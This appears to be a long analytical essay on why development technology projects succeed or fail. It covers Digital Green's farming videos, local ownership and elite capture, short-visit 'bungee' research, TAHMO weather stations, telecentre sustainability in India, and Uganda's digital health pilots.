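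Jeevika later extended the videos to 3,000 more villages, and by J-PAL's count Digital Green has reached 7.2 million farmers in twelve countries. But in the two Indian trials, Digital Green multiplied adoption by nearly eight where the comparison villages had no local facilitator and made no difference where they had one. The trials differed in other ways too. For example, a farmer in Karnataka could count as an adopter by trying any of several fairly simple practices. Still, the results suggest that much of the original gain came from the facilitators and their frequent meetings.

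In Ethiopia, the government and Digital Green introduced the videos together, and *Accelerating technical change through ICTs* (2022) covers the trial that followed. Slotznick and colleagues report that adding videos cost $16 to $30 for each extra farmer who took up a practice, and would cost $3 to $6 if every village in the trial districts had them. The videos may also have led advisers to visit more farmers. In the second year, 45 per cent of farmers in the video areas had a visit, against 38 per cent elsewhere.

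### Would a strong partner have succeeded anyway?

Digital Green looks for partners with farming experience and strong ties to the community (Harvin 2013, *Delivering Extension Services through Participatory Videos*). This is sensible, but it makes the partner's contribution hard to measure, because such an organisation might do well with any tool.

Suppose a strong charity's posters persuade 40 farmers in 100 to try something new, and its videos persuade 50. A weak charity's posters persuade 5 and its videos 15. Switching from posters to videos adds 10 farmers in both places, and the 35-farmer gap between the charities is the same with either method. Someone who compares only the video projects will find 50 adopters against 15, and may conclude that a good partner made the videos work. Strong organisations can also turn down projects that look unpromising, while weak ones may accept whatever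 a donor offers. Good partners and good projects would then appear together in a survey of partnerships, even if neither had improved the other.

In the Indian trials, GREEN Foundation in Karnataka and Jeevika in Bihar worked both in villages that got the videos and in villages that didn't. The trials therefore show the effect of adding videos to a partner's work, but can't show how much the partner itself contributed.

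The Uganda project comes closest to testing the videos without such a partner. Farmers watched the videos on tablets, with no farm advice service to support the project. They still learned more, changed some of their practices and reported higher yields. This suggests that outsiders can achieve something without a strong organisation in place. The study can't show whether a partner would have added to these gains, because the comparison farmers had no training at all.

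A strong partner may also gain little from a project despite good results, because it was already doing the job well, as Linden's trials in Gujarat suggested.

### Go-betweens and champions

ICTD researchers use "intermediary" for a person who stands between a technology and the people it is meant to help. In Karnataka, audiences often left before a video ended if nobody was there to discuss it, whatever the subject. When the team put videos on local cable or lent DVDs to households, only the most progressive farmers took much notice. Most people stayed to the end when there was a lively facilitator. Many facilitators had also been the first in their village to try a practice, so they could talk about their own results.

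These observations came from a team that believed in its method, but they fit older evidence. Gandhi and colleagues cite work at Stanford in the 1970s, where engineering students who watched recorded lectures with a tutor did better than students who watched alone or attended the live lectures.

Intermediaries can also limit a project. Gandhi and colleagues observe that farm advisers tend to stay in touch with richer farmers, who are more willing to experiment. In Bihar, some facilitators lacked the skills to lead a discussion, and others became discouraged when their pay was late.

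Many projects also depend on a champion, a motivated person inside the partner organisation who pushes the work forward without being required to, like the people who kept telecentres running. For IDinsight's *Supporting Digital Green*, researchers interviewed 57 Digital Green staff and government officials, and 20 farmers. Slotznick and colleagues list champions inside the state government among the reasons the videos became routine in Andhra Pradesh. In Ethiopia, well-informed champions passed the method on to other teams.

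A project that depends on a champion is at risk if that person leaves. Senior officials in Indian states often move to another post after a short time, and their successors may prefer projects of their own. The project also loses the champion's contacts and authority. This risk is hard to measure because a project that loses its champion may also lose the person who would have reported on it.

One precaution is to make the work part of somebody's job. Ethiopia's government put video screenings into farm advisers' job descriptions, and colleges trained more than 1,500 advisers to run them. In Bihar, Digital Green promoted its best facilitators to supervise the others. These steps help, but a formal requirement is less effective than an enthusiastic person with a budget. A study of the Ethiopian programme found that almost every district it covered had included videos in its annual plan, but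 most had not set aside the money to run them.

### When a partner's interests differ

A capable partner may still have good reasons to hold back. Shi and colleagues gave the example of kidney exchange, in which hospitals keep their easily matched pairs of patients and donors for themselves. *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* (Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues, 2019) found that 62 per cent of all exchange transplants in the United States between 2008 and 2014 took place within a single hospital and outside the three national exchanges.

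They explain the hospitals' behaviour with blood types. Patients with type O blood can accept only a type O kidney, so type O donors are especially valuable. A hospital might have two type A patients, each with a type O donor of the wrong tissue type.

- If the hospital swaps the two donors itself, both patients get a kidney.
- If it registers both pairs with a national exchange, each patient has about an 80 per cent chance of a match, so the hospital can expect 1.6 transplants.
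- The exchange could use the same two pairs to make just under three transplants across the country, because the type O kidneys would go to patients who can't use any other.

Hospitals also have a financial reason to keep their pairs, since the largest exchange charged them about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant. But a doctor who cared only about her own patients would also keep both pairs. *KPD Priority Points*, a proposal from the American transplant network (OPTN), acknowledges that centres often want to act in their patients' best interest. Appeals to goodwill are therefore unlikely to change much.

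Agarwal and colleagues propose that exchanges reward each hospital for the extra transplants its pairs make possible, for example by prioritising its hard-to-match patients. They estimate that fixing the market's problems could increase exchange transplants by 30 to 63 per cent. Rewards alone would probably not be enough, and they also suggest reforming how hospitals recover their costs or requiring them to take part. They could not tell from their data how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards.

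The exchanges have since changed some of their rules. The National Kidney Registry, the largest, began to experiment with rewards for registering easily matched patients and donors. Its *Paired Exchange Results Quarterly Report* (2021) for the end of 2019 listed the centres that contributed the most "liquidity", meaning pairs and donors that make other matches possible. When the World Economic Forum (2019) published a profile of Agarwal, his work was still being implemented and its impact was not yet easy to quantify. The official national programme revised the points it uses to rank possible matches, and Booker, Leishman and colleagues (2021), in *An Early Look at the OPTN Kidney Paired Donation Pilot Program*, found no statistically significant change in the first results. The theory of what hospitals want is convincing, but there is little evidence yet that new rules have changed their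 behaviour.

Rewards can cause trouble in ICTD projects too. Some of Digital Green's partner governments in India use its database of adoptions to set performance pay for front-line staff, who collect the data themselves. Auditors who visited farmers' fields could confirm only 23 per cent of the recorded adoptions in 2015, rising to 65 per cent by 2017. Pay may not be the only reason for errors, because some advisers in Ethiopia misunderstood how to check whether a farmer had adopted a practice. The correlation between the Ethiopian government's adoption records and an independent survey was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With a correlation that low, an official using the records would have had little idea which farmers had really changed their practices, although Slotznick and colleagues considered the data reasonably accurate based on the audits and the survey.

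## Who counts as local, and what does ownership consist of?

Shi and colleagues' 2020 survey gives the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory (TAHMO), a network of weather stations, as one example of AI for social good applying the lesson about local buy-in. Two scientists, one in the United States and one in the Netherlands, came up with the idea for the network, which the survey describes as "owned and operated by Africans". That could mean that Africans hold the legal title to the stations, run the offices, pay the bills or have the power to close the network down, and a project can meet one of these conditions without the others. It also matters which Africans own and operate it, because an official in a capital city and a farmer who needs a forecast may want different things from the same station.

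### From being asked to being in charge

Local people can take part in a project in at least five ways, which give them increasing power.

| Degree of involvement | What local people can do | What outsiders usually still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Give their opinions | Whether to act on them |
| Consent | Agree or refuse to take part | What the project is for |
| Co-design | Shape how the system works | Whether the project goes ahead, and its budget |
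| Decision | Choose the goals or pick between options | How much money there is, and on what terms |
| Control | Spend the money, hire the staff, hold the data and stop the project | Whether to keep funding it |

The order is only approximate. A health ministry that had no part in designing a system may still be able to ban it, and villagers who helped design one may have no say over its budget.

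Even consent is hard to get right. *The Ethical Limits of Bungee Research in ICTD* (Dearden and Tucker, 2015) cites work on researchers who speak through a translator to people who have never met a researcher. Those people may be unable to tell a foreign aid project from a study that will bring them nothing. Tucker, a computer scientist at the University of the Western Cape in South Africa, has argued that researchers need "informed participation" as well as informed consent, so that they don't hide their research aims from participants.

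Different people can hold different parts of the control over a project. The right to stop it is worth checking first, because a partner that can't refuse has little to bargain with over money, staff or data.

### Who speaks for a community

Officials can fully support a project that its intended users never wanted or can't use. ICTworks' *Why ICT4D Projects Fail Even With Community Engagement* (2020) gives the example of a town council willing to have a free internet connection that other residents may not know how to use.

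Residents can also have opposing interests. A project in Bangladesh introduced smart cards for bus fares to shorten waiting times and reduce fraud. Drivers had been overcharging passengers, and people generally accepted this because drivers earned so little. Dearden and Tucker report that the cards cut drivers' income by more than they could bear, which caused serious trouble in the industry. Both groups were local, so a design team that had consulted only passengers could have claimed strong local support. Interests can differ within a household as well. In rural Zambia, some husbands used the call logs on their wives' phones to check whom the women had been talking to.

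People sometimes oppose a project for reasons that are hard to judge from outside. In 2014 IBM's research laboratory in Nairobi launched Project Lucy to apply the company's Watson AI system to African problems. Its researchers considered using face recognition to record which children came to school. According to Iazzolino and Stremlau, school leaders opposed the idea because each school's funding depended on its number of pupils, while pupils compared the roll call to surveillance. Accurate counts might have taken money from schools that badly needed it, or exposed schools that were claiming funds for absent children. A rule to respect local wishes would have ruled out face recognition in either case.

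Development economists have studied these problems on a much larger scale than ICTD researchers. Over about a decade, the World Bank put almost $85 billion into projects that gave local people a part in choosing or running public works and services. *Localizing Development* (Mansuri and Rao, 2013) reviewed almost 500 studies of such projects and of the transfer of power to local governments. Participants tended to be male, and to be richer, better educated, better connected politically and of higher social status than non-participants. One reason is that a poor person may lose more by spending a day at a meeting. Poor people also often benefited less, because the spending usually followed the preferences of the elite.

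This is called elite capture. Mansuri and Rao found that it tended to be worse in communities that were poor or remote, where few people could read, or where inequalities of caste, race or gender were large. Many ICTD and AI projects choose places like these.

An open meeting can give the wrong answer about what a community wants. In an invented village of 100 adults, 30 own land and want an app for crop prices, while 70 work for wages and want an app for finding work. Eighteen landowners and seven labourers come to the design meeting, which chooses crop prices by 18 votes to 7. A vote of the whole village would have favoured the job app by 70 to 30, but the design team can still truthfully report that the community chose the crop-price app.

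In their review, Mansuri and Rao found little evidence for donors' long-held belief that a community's willingness to contribute its own money proves its commitment. The evidence that exists suggests that such contributions tend to exclude the poorest. They also found that people were more satisfied with decisions they had taken part in, even when their participation had not changed the outcome. This may be a good reason to let people take part, but it also makes a community's satisfaction weak evidence that a system is useful. The few studies of facilitators also support Heeks's warning that villagers may tell outsiders what the outsiders want to hear.

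Some remedies have worked. India reserves seats on village councils, and some council presidencies, for women and disadvantaged groups. These quotas made politicians pay more attention to those groups, and women who had held a reserved seat were more likely to run later for an open one. Mansuri and Rao found virtually no evidence on whether a similar rule works in donors' community projects. They also found that elections gave people a clearer way to punish unpopular choices than informal meetings did. Participants in a software team's design workshop cannot vote against the team.

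Overall, participation modestly improved health and schooling but had only a limited effect on income poverty. Community health groups had virtually no effect on their own, but combining them with trained staff or better clinics reduced deaths among mothers and infants by more than the staff and clinics did alone. This resembles Toyama's account of technology as an amplifier, with participation in the place of technology. The few studies that compared community-managed construction projects with government ones found that the community projects were better built, although an outside agency had closely supervised those projects.

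Rao recommended a "sandwich" of participation from below and supervision from above, according to the World Bank's *When do Participatory Development Projects Work?* (2012). In Brazil's family health programme, for example, municipal governments manage the work and the health ministry supervises them. The programme costs about $30 per person and has greatly improved the health of babies and young children. The best results came where a capable state stayed involved, which counts against defining local ownership as freedom from central control.

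The review covers what Mansuri and Rao call induced participation, which governments and donors set out to create. It deliberately leaves out organic participation, where people organise themselves, sometimes against their own government. Its findings are therefore a good guide to projects whose organisers get a grant first and then look for a community, but they are of little use for projects that a community starts itself.

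### Three projects that worked with the community and still fell short

ICTD researchers had often blamed failure on teams that did not involve the community. Suzana Brown and Alan Mickelson challenged this in a 2019 article about three well-planned projects in Nepal, Rwanda and Peru, whose teams had worked with local partners. Each project had some success, but none produced the results its team expected.

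According to the article's abstract, which appears in Experientia's *Lack of partnership with key community members causes ICT4D projects to fail*, the people who carried out the programme in each project had not helped design it. In a summary for ICTworks, Brown instead stresses that the teams had consulted local governments and community groups and assumed that these groups' needs were the same as everyone else's. The teams also missed local customs that affected the results, because they had not talked to the people who could have explained them.

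Leaving out the staff who will run a programme and leaving out most of the residents call for different remedies. In the first case, the staff may run the programme badly even though residents want it. In the second, competent staff may deliver something that only the council asked for. A team with time for only a few more interviews would need to know which group it had left out.

The three cases are enough to refute the article's main target, the idea that working with local partners guarantees success. Its positive lesson is much harder to accept. Brown and Mickelson conclude that even an almost imperceptible failure to include everyone in everything can lead to outcomes far from those expected. Every project leaves somebody out of something, so this could explain any failure. They analysed no successful projects, which would presumably have left people out too. M-Pesa, for example, succeeded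 although Kenya's phone company did not involve every user in every aspect of it.

Brown reasonably recommends a longer design period and conversations with all parts of the community, but Mansuri and Rao's findings suggest that more meetings may bring in more of the same kinds of people unless someone deliberately seeks out the rest of the community.

### Bungee research

Researchers who stay for only a few days are especially likely to hear from the people who are easiest to meet. Mary Brydon-Miller, who writes about community development, called such work "bungee research". In the ICTD version, engineers from a rich country, or from a privileged group in the same country, visit a community to study a problem, go home to build a solution, and return briefly to test it. They publish the results in journals and at conferences that the people they studied usually can't access.

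Dearden and Tucker (2016), in *Moving ICTD Research Beyond Bungee Jumping*, argue that this is inefficient, because it spends money on salaries and flights for people who lack local knowledge. It can also do harm. In one poor community, researchers thanked a family with a school bag, which caused anger and jealousy among the neighbours. The director of one charity spoke of "hit and run researchers" who had damaged trust that her organisation had spent years building.

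Dearden and Tucker take their ethical argument from medicine. Under one set of guidelines for health research in developing countries, a study is unethical if it can't produce reliable and useful knowledge, because it wastes resources that could do good elsewhere. Dearden and Tucker apply this to ICTD, where visitors often misunderstand the conditions they are designing for. Medical critics also objected to "parachute research", in which foreigners run the whole study and leave behind no local researchers who could turn the findings into policy. Similarly, an ICTD project can leave behind a machine that nobody nearby knows how to repair when it breaks.

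Dearden and Tucker object to relying on short visits as the main way of working, but they do not want to ban them. New technology increasingly depends on networks of specialists, and poor communities are often cut off from them, so some of the engineering will continue to happen far away.

Tucker had worked like this himself. Around 2001 he and his students began occasionally visiting a Deaf organisation in Cape Town to try out technology. In 2004 they set up a computer laboratory in its community centre and came every Wednesday. After a couple of years, Deaf people started to avoid the laboratory on Wednesdays. The researchers then proposed running surveys at the organisation's monthly social gathering, but its members wanted to keep that for socialising. The researchers changed their plans both times, so the members had the power to refuse.

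The project later hired Deaf people to run the laboratory. When one of them took on more of the technical work, the researchers stayed away, because if they came he would only watch them fix things. They helped him by email and text message, and came in person for serious faults.

Tucker's other project was in Mankosi, a rural area of the Eastern Cape, 16 hours' drive from his university. His team first made short visits to explore telehealth (remote medical care), then stayed longer, and a colleague moved into one of the villages. As the relationship developed, residents' interests shaped the work more, and it shifted from telehealth to a wireless communications network. Residents formed a cooperative called Zenzeleni, and the researchers helped it through the legal process of becoming a licensed telecoms provider. When the network needed stronger antennas, the university posted them and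 left the installation to the local team, who devised their own protection against rain and wind.

Even while living in the village, the researchers worried that residents would depend on them too much, or ask why they should use "the white man's network". Residents more quickly accepted students who spoke their language and had a similar background, and these students sometimes found the root of an issue before researchers who had lived there for a long time.

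Both accounts come from the person who led the projects, and neither compares the community with one that had no such project, so they can't show that longer stays produce better technology. They do show that control can move from a university to residents, because the cooperative's license is a legal fact that doesn't depend on the project leader's judgment. That transfer took more than ten years, and few research grants last that long.

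The debate has led to a set of minimum ethical standards, which ICTworks says came out of workshops with ICTD researchers across the world. Dearden's *Minimum ethical standards for ICTD/ICT4D research* refers to earlier guides such as Canada's rules for research with First Nations, Inuit and Métis peoples. Because the workshops were with researchers, the standards reflect researchers' view of what they owe to others. The standards are meant for conferences, journals and research networks to adopt, and have no force where they are not adopted.

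### Is TAHMO African-owned?

The idea for TAHMO came from a study in Ghana in 2006. John Selker, a hydrologist at Oregon State University, was trying to measure how much rain trees catch but could not find enough rainfall records to finish the work. He and Nick van de Giesen of Delft University of Technology planned a cheap weather station that would send its readings over the mobile phone network.

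TAHMO's two founders set it up in 2014 as a Dutch not-for-profit foundation, according to *The first five years of the Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological observatory (TAHMO)* (van de Giesen, Annor and colleagues, 2019). *Trans-African Hydro-Meteorological Observatory* (Hochreutener, 2017) listed both founders as directors. The chief executive was Frank Annor, a water resources expert who works at Delft and at Kwame Nkrumah University of Science and Technology in Ghana.

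*Building Better Weather Networks* (Eos, 2025) reports that by late 2025 TAHMO had more than 750 stations in 23 countries, with its headquarters in Nairobi and Annor still in charge. TAHMO owns the stations itself. The same article describes 3D-PAWS, an American project that helps national weather services make their own stations with 3D printers and has installed more than 250 in six African countries.

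| | TAHMO | 3D-PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Stations | TAHMO owns them | Each country owns its own |
| Money | Mostly grants and projects, with some income from subscriptions planned | Grants at first, then each country's own budget |
| Staff | TAHMO's engineers in Africa | National weather services, after training |
| Data | National agencies receive it directly, and researchers can use it for published studies | Usually in a free public database |
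| Right to stop | A country may halt data collection | A country controls its own stations |

Much of TAHMO's money has come from outside Africa. A grant from IBM paid for 300 stations, and van de Giesen mentions European Union projects as a source of experience with paying customers. One of these is TEMBO Africa, which the European Commission is funding from 2023 to 2026. According to the Group on Earth Observations' *In Situ Observations and Modeling for Weather, Water, Environment, and Climate Services*, income from the project's services should keep TAHMO's weather data free. In Meteorological Technology International in 2024, van de Giesen expected subscriptions to bring in 20 per cent of income by 2026. Even if he was right, outside projects would supply most of the rest.

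The evidence supports the survey's description of TAHMO as "operated by Africans" fairly well, but "owned by Africans" is doubtful. TAHMO began as a Dutch foundation, its founders were its directors in 2017, and no African government or community holds title to the stations. A Dutch foundation can have an African board, so TAHMO's origin doesn't settle whether Africans own it. The people who can appoint the board and replace the chief executive control TAHMO, wherever its offices are.

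African governments do have some power, because each agreement allows the state to halt data collection. More than 90 per cent of the stations are at secondary schools, but the agreements give no comparable right to head teachers or nearby farmers.

The missing ownership may matter little to the people who use the forecasts, since a warning that keeps a fisherman ashore protects him whoever owns the rain gauge. TAHMO stations were part of a World Meteorological Organization project to improve storm warnings on Lake Victoria, where bad weather used to kill thousands of people a year. The warnings reduced weather-related deaths by an estimated 30 per cent, but that figure covers the whole project, so how much TAHMO contributed is unknown.

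Countries that own 3D-PAWS stations are also supposed to pay for their upkeep after a few years. The American aid agency USAID, a major funder of the project, closed in July 2025, and the project's developers were waiting to hear how this would affect them. A country that has learned to make and repair its own stations is better prepared to lose a funder, if its budget can cover the work.

### Who controls language data

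Who controls the data is a more pressing question for language data than for weather data, because language data comes directly from people's speech and writing. AI systems need large collections of text and recordings, and most African and indigenous languages have little of either in digital form, so whoever collects this data has something technology companies may want.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to the tribes of that region. It asked speakers of te reo Māori, the Māori language, to record sentences, and used the recordings to build speech recognition. Its licence uses the word *kaitiakitanga* (guardianship) and treats the broadcaster as the guardian of data that the community has entrusted to it. Others need its permission to use the data.

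Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages, has published most of its datasets openly. Iazzolino and Stremlau mention it as one of the organisations that want to "decolonise" AI, and add that Microsoft and Mozilla take part and Google funds it. The companies' involvement makes it fair to ask whether the network has ever turned down something a funder wanted, though it doesn't prove that they set its agenda.

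| | Te Hiku Media | Masakhane |
|---|---|---|
| Who is local | Tribes of one region | Researchers from many countries and language groups |
| Who may use the data | People with the broadcaster's permission | Mostly anyone, under open licences |
| Outside support | Includes the New Zealand government | Includes Google |

With open data, a student in Lagos can build a translation tool without asking permission, but so can a company with far more computers, which may get a product to market first. Guardianship lets a community refuse uses it dislikes or set conditions, but it slows access for everyone else.

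Guardianship also needs an institution that speakers accept as their representative. Te Hiku Media already had ties to its listeners through radio, but people speak te reo Māori far outside the tribes that own the broadcaster. It is hard to imagine one body acting as guardian for the hundreds of languages spoken across Africa. For a language with no such institution, choosing a guardian would bring back the problem of elite capture.

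### Is outside intervention itself the problem?

Postcolonial critics would not be satisfied by better meetings and fairer licences. They see a continuation of colonial rule in projects where rich countries define what is wrong with poor ones and then supply the solution. Dearden and Tucker mention this objection to measuring development purely by income, because the models come from donors and may serve donors' interests. They favour the "capabilities" approach, which defines development as people's freedom to live lives they have reason to value. Under this definition, deciding for oneself is part of development, so a project that raised incomes but left people with less say over their lives would be at least partly a failure.

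Iazzolino and Stremlau criticize technology companies. They borrow an idea from Tania Murray Li, who studied development in Indonesia, that experts "render technical" the problems they want to treat. For example, experts who describe hunger as a shortage of crop data make it a job for data scientists and leave out questions such as who owns the land. Iazzolino and Stremlau argue that AI for social good does this on a large scale, and so gives companies authority over matters that citizens should debate.

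Companies can also gain from social good projects. A former research director of a large corporation in East Africa explained that no country would refuse help with flood forecasting. Once the forecasts work, the company can point to them when it offers the government its cloud services. The Danish Refugee Council worked with IBM to predict where people fleeing Myanmar and Afghanistan would go. According to a project manager, one of IBM's reasons for taking part was to learn how to improve its model.

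Projects that look entirely local can still depend on foreign companies. Most African start-ups without AI specialists rent AI services from Microsoft, Google or IBM. An executive at one global company admitted that firms like his offer small companies access to a model in the hope that they will build on the provider's cloud, where the provider can charge them "an arm and a leg". A charity might own its app, its office and its data, while a foreign company could raise the price of the model the app relies on or withdraw it.

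Abeba Birhane, who leads the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, goes further and would abandon the label "AI for good". In *AI for Good* (Birhane, 2026), an interview given shortly before the AI summit in India, she argues that ending hunger or violence against women requires political will and negotiation, which no technology can supply. She adds that AI systems learn the prejudices in their training data, so good intentions do not make them safe. She also objects that the label lets companies answer their critics by pointing to charitable projects while their main business does damage elsewhere. She would rather support small organisations that build technology out of care for their own communities.

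Governments sometimes apply technical solutions to political problems, as when Kerala computerised ration-card applications while leaving the understaffed office that handled them almost unchanged. But many social problems have both political and technical parts. Poverty in Kenya has political causes, and mobile money still appears to have reduced it. A company's harmful conduct elsewhere is a good reason to refuse to depend on it, but that conduct does not show whether a particular flood warning is accurate.

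Local control can be harmful too. Iazzolino and Stremlau recall that American computer companies supplied equipment that strengthened South Africa's apartheid government, which fully controlled how it used the machines. They also report that Nigeria, Rwanda, Ethiopia and Senegal have put "digital sovereignty" on the political agenda, with laws that require organisations to store some data within the country. Such laws reduce foreign companies' power, but may transfer it to a government that its citizens have reason to fear.

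Iazzolino and Stremlau qualify their argument by noting that the companies, foundations and international organisations behind AI for social good do not all share the same goals, and that researchers still need to study how African governments bargain with them. A company that hopes to sell cloud services may still produce good forecasts, in which case the government has to weigh the benefit against what it will later pay for those services.

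Birhane wants governments to demand sound evidence before they accept claims about AI's benefits. She says it will take time to learn how far AI is changing society, and describes her prediction of harm to people at the margins as an intuition. The same standard of evidence should apply to the small community projects she prefers. She says she knows of many that do excellent work, but she names none in the interview and gives no results.

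Zenzeleni, a telecoms cooperative owned by residents of Mankosi, began with short visits by university researchers who wanted to try out telehealth. Outside intervention can therefore lead to local ownership, though most visiting researchers leave nothing similar behind. Supporters of local ownership would also need to show that the cooperative gives residents cheaper or better service than an ordinary phone company would.

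## What keeps a project running after the outside team leaves?

Owning a system does not pay for its repairs. The members of Zenzeleni still need money for new antennas and someone who can install them, even though the cooperative belongs to them. The Catholic Relief Services manual made a similar distinction between lasting finance and local ownership, but those two headings are too broad to explain why a particular project stopped. It helps to separate four kinds of sustainability:

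- Financial: somebody pays the costs every year after the first grant ends.
- Technical: somebody within reach can repair faults, update the software and train new users.
- Institutional: an organisation treats the system as part of its normal work, with posts, a budget and rules that outlast the people who introduced it.
- Political: the people in power want the system to continue, or at least do not stop it.

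A project can have one kind and lack another, like the Ethiopian video screenings that districts planned but mostly did not fund.

A project can be financially sustainable without earning its own income. Drawing on visits to more than 25 sites, most of them in India, Keniston pointed out in *Notes on Sustainability* that if the benefits were large enough, governments might run village computer centres like schools and pay for them from taxes. He thought this was far off in India, where primary schools themselves needed money. In the meantime, charities tended to pay for a few demonstration projects and then expect them to support themselves.

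### The telecentres of Tamil Nadu

The Sustainable Access in Rural India (SARI) project, in the state of Tamil Nadu, tested that expectation. According to *Social Diffusion of Telecenters*, it was one of the first Indian projects that tried to make rural telecentres financially self-sustaining. n-Logue Communications, a start-up that grew out of SARI, supported the project's telecentres.

In *Sustainability Failures of Rural Telecenters*, Best and Kumar (2008) followed a project for several years. It had up to 100 internet facilities in more than 50 villages. Private owners opened 36 telecentres between November 2001 and February 2004, and 32 of them had closed by May 2005. Most of the 42 telecentres that a local charity opened and ran in the same area were still working then.

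Best and Kumar studied why some kiosks lasted longer than others. The best predictor was the owner's satisfaction with n-Logue. Kiosks whose owners were satisfied with its institutional and technical support stayed open about a year longer, on average, than those whose owners were dissatisfied. A year is a long time for this group, since no kiosk could have been open for more than three and a half years by the end of the study.

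Money was the second reason kiosks closed, and 85 per cent of the operators interviewed named it as a major cause. Kiosks lasted longer if the owner already had computer training or employed a trained operator.

A kiosk loses customers when its connection fails, and an untrained owner depends entirely on the company to fix it. Operators had little margin for lost income. Keniston estimated that they expected to earn 2,000 to 3,000 rupees a month after costs, often while repaying a loan for the equipment, and they soon left if they earned less.

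The comparison doesn't show that charities keep telecentres open and businesses don't, because nobody randomly assigned villages to the charity or to private owners. The charity may have picked villages where it already had loyal members. It may also have covered losses that would have bankrupted a shopkeeper. If so, its kiosks lasted because they were subsidised, and those still open after three years might not survive without that help.

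The finding about n-Logue has a different weakness, which is that a kiosk's failure may have caused some of its owner's dissatisfaction with the supplier. The kiosks also opened at different times. One that opened in February 2004 had to last only 15 months to count as a survivor in May 2005, while one that opened in November 2001 had to last 42.

The private kiosk closures are still strong evidence against the business model. If nearly nine in ten owners in one area give up within a few years, the model did not work there, whatever the charity did. eGov, an Indian trade magazine, describes the same network of more than 80 kiosks as running on a "self-sustainable rural entrepreneurship model", and reports that the state government planned to extend it to ten districts. A planner who copied the model after reading only that account would not have known that most of its private kiosks had closed.

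### Free services or paying customers

In *Rethinking Telecentre Sustainability*, Mayanja, who worked for the support network telecentre.org, described how telecentre managers had to choose between charging users and raising money elsewhere. The M. S. Swaminathan Foundation gave villagers near Pondicherry free information and covered the cost with money from the government and others, because its staff feared that charging would shut out the people it existed for. Drishtee, a company with about 1,000 franchised kiosks, lent owners the money to start and charged them around 500 rupees a month for support. It cut its original 58 services to the 16 that customers would pay for.

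The foundation's centres depended on donors, and Drishtee's suited towns better than poor villages. Mayanja recommended combining the two approaches, with a centre charging for printing photos or playing games and using the income to keep farm and health advice free. He gave examples from Benin and India but no financial accounts, so it is hard to tell how much of the cost of the free services the paid ones covered.

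Project budgets also tended to leave out many costs. Keniston listed nine kinds, including the cost of closing down. Nearly every project counted the equipment, and many counted the operator's pay. Almost none counted its planners' salaries, and he knew of no project that counted the interest its money could have earned elsewhere. Computers wore out quickly in monsoon and desert regions, software crashed, and operators left and needed replacing. A pilot that leaves out these costs looks cheaper than it is, and the partner that takes it over later learns the true cost.

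### Why Uganda stopped new health pilots

Health workers call small trials that never grow "pilotitis". In *Beyond pilotitis*, Huang, Blaschke and Lucas (2017) explain that such trials look better than they are partly because organisers often leave out of their costs the free work of their own staff, donated equipment and discounts from phone companies, which tend to disappear when the trial ends.

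Uganda became the best-known case of stalled pilots. A World Bank blog post mapped more than 50 digital health pilots there and predicted that most would remain "pilots for life". McCann (2012), then at UNICEF in Kampala, wrote in *A Ugandan mHealth Moratorium Is a Good Thing* that aid agencies each wanted their own branded software. One agency might track medicine shortages on Samsung phones in one district while another used BlackBerries elsewhere, and the two systems could not exchange data.

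In January 2012, Uganda's health ministry halted all new digital health projects unless it approved them. James Zere of CEHURD, a Ugandan health-rights group, reports that the halt was to last until the ministry had written policy guidelines. Huang and colleagues add that new systems would have to exchange data with other systems, meet the ministry's data requirements and be sustainable. The ministry's *National eHealth Strategy* argues that without a national plan, donors and government would keep paying twice for systems that could not be connected.

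Some commenters objected to McCann's article. One said the central ministry in another East African country had made a remote district switch from a regional system that worked well to an unfinished national one that staff did not trust. Another argued that donors will always want some control over the data they pay to collect, so a ministry should set data standards and leave the choice of device and software open. McCann replied that this was close to what Uganda was doing. A third, a Ugandan doctor who also wrote software, said pen and paper would be enough if they could give Ugandans the best possible health.

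mTrac was one of the few projects the ministry let through. Health workers used their own phones to text weekly reports of disease cases and medicine stocks, following the ministry's existing forms. It had started as a pilot in two districts in 2009 and 2010. By March 2013 it covered every government health facility in the country, and by June 2015 about 4,400 facilities, including private ones.

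Launching mTrac nationally cost about $4.5 million, or roughly $1,000 per facility, and foreign donors paid most of this. The ministry then took over paying for internet connections and software maintenance, but not for text messages. In the terms used above, mTrac was institutionally sustainable but only partly financially sustainable.

The share of facilities without the main malaria medicines fell from 25 to 14 per cent over 18 months. This is encouraging but does not prove that mTrac worked, because Huang and colleagues report no comparison group, and Blaschke worked for UNICEF, which built the software underneath mTrac. Village volunteers also reported their stocks, but the supply chain could not deliver what they lacked, and the organisers suspended that part of the system. This fits Toyama's argument that technology amplifies existing capacity, because the messages arrived but the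 capacity to act on them was missing.

The halt did not end pilotitis. Clare Ashaba writes in ICTworks' *Moving From e-Chaos to Uganda's New Digital Health Strategy* (2023) that Uganda had piloted more than 50 digital health tools over the previous decade, that many were now redundant, and that partners were still reluctant to connect theirs to national systems. The government was again calling for an end to pilots, and she doubted that it would work better the second time. Her figure is suspiciously close to the one on the old map, so we can't tell from it whether the number of pilots rose or fell. But the cause had not changed, since each donor still had its own budget and results to report.

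China avoided this problem by paying for a single system itself. The SARS epidemic of 2003 frightened the whole country and exposed how slowly hospitals reported new diseases. With the political support this created, the government invested about $100 million in a national reporting network. By the end of 2010, some 68,000 facilities were using it. But doctors had to enter the same patient twice, once for the government and once for their own hospital, because the designers had put speed ahead of connecting the two systems.

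### DHIS2 and thirty years of training

Uganda's health ministry chose DHIS2 as its national standard in 2011. DHIS2 is free, open-source software that clinics and districts use to record numbers such as vaccinations, births and malaria cases. Developers in South Africa wrote the first version in 1996 with support from the University of Oslo, and it reached every South African health district by 2001.

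In Uganda, the health reporting software DHIS2 spread to all 112 districts by July 2012. Huang and colleagues cite an evaluation in which completeness rose from 36 to 85 per cent for monthly outpatient reports and from 21 to 56 per cent for inpatient reports. Fuller reports don't always lead to better decisions, because staff may struggle to interpret the data. Huang and colleagues also cite a South African study in which 64 per cent of staff had poor numerical skills.

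The HISP Centre's *Strategy Update 2026-2028* describes how its health data software, DHIS2, stayed in use after its projects ended. The centre, at the University of Oslo, has maintained the core software and worked with ministries since 1994. Twenty-four independent local groups, mainly in Africa and Asia, help ministries adapt the software and train staff, and most of their leaders did doctoral research at the centre. Seventy-five countries now use DHIS2 as their national record of health data, covering about 3.2 billion people.

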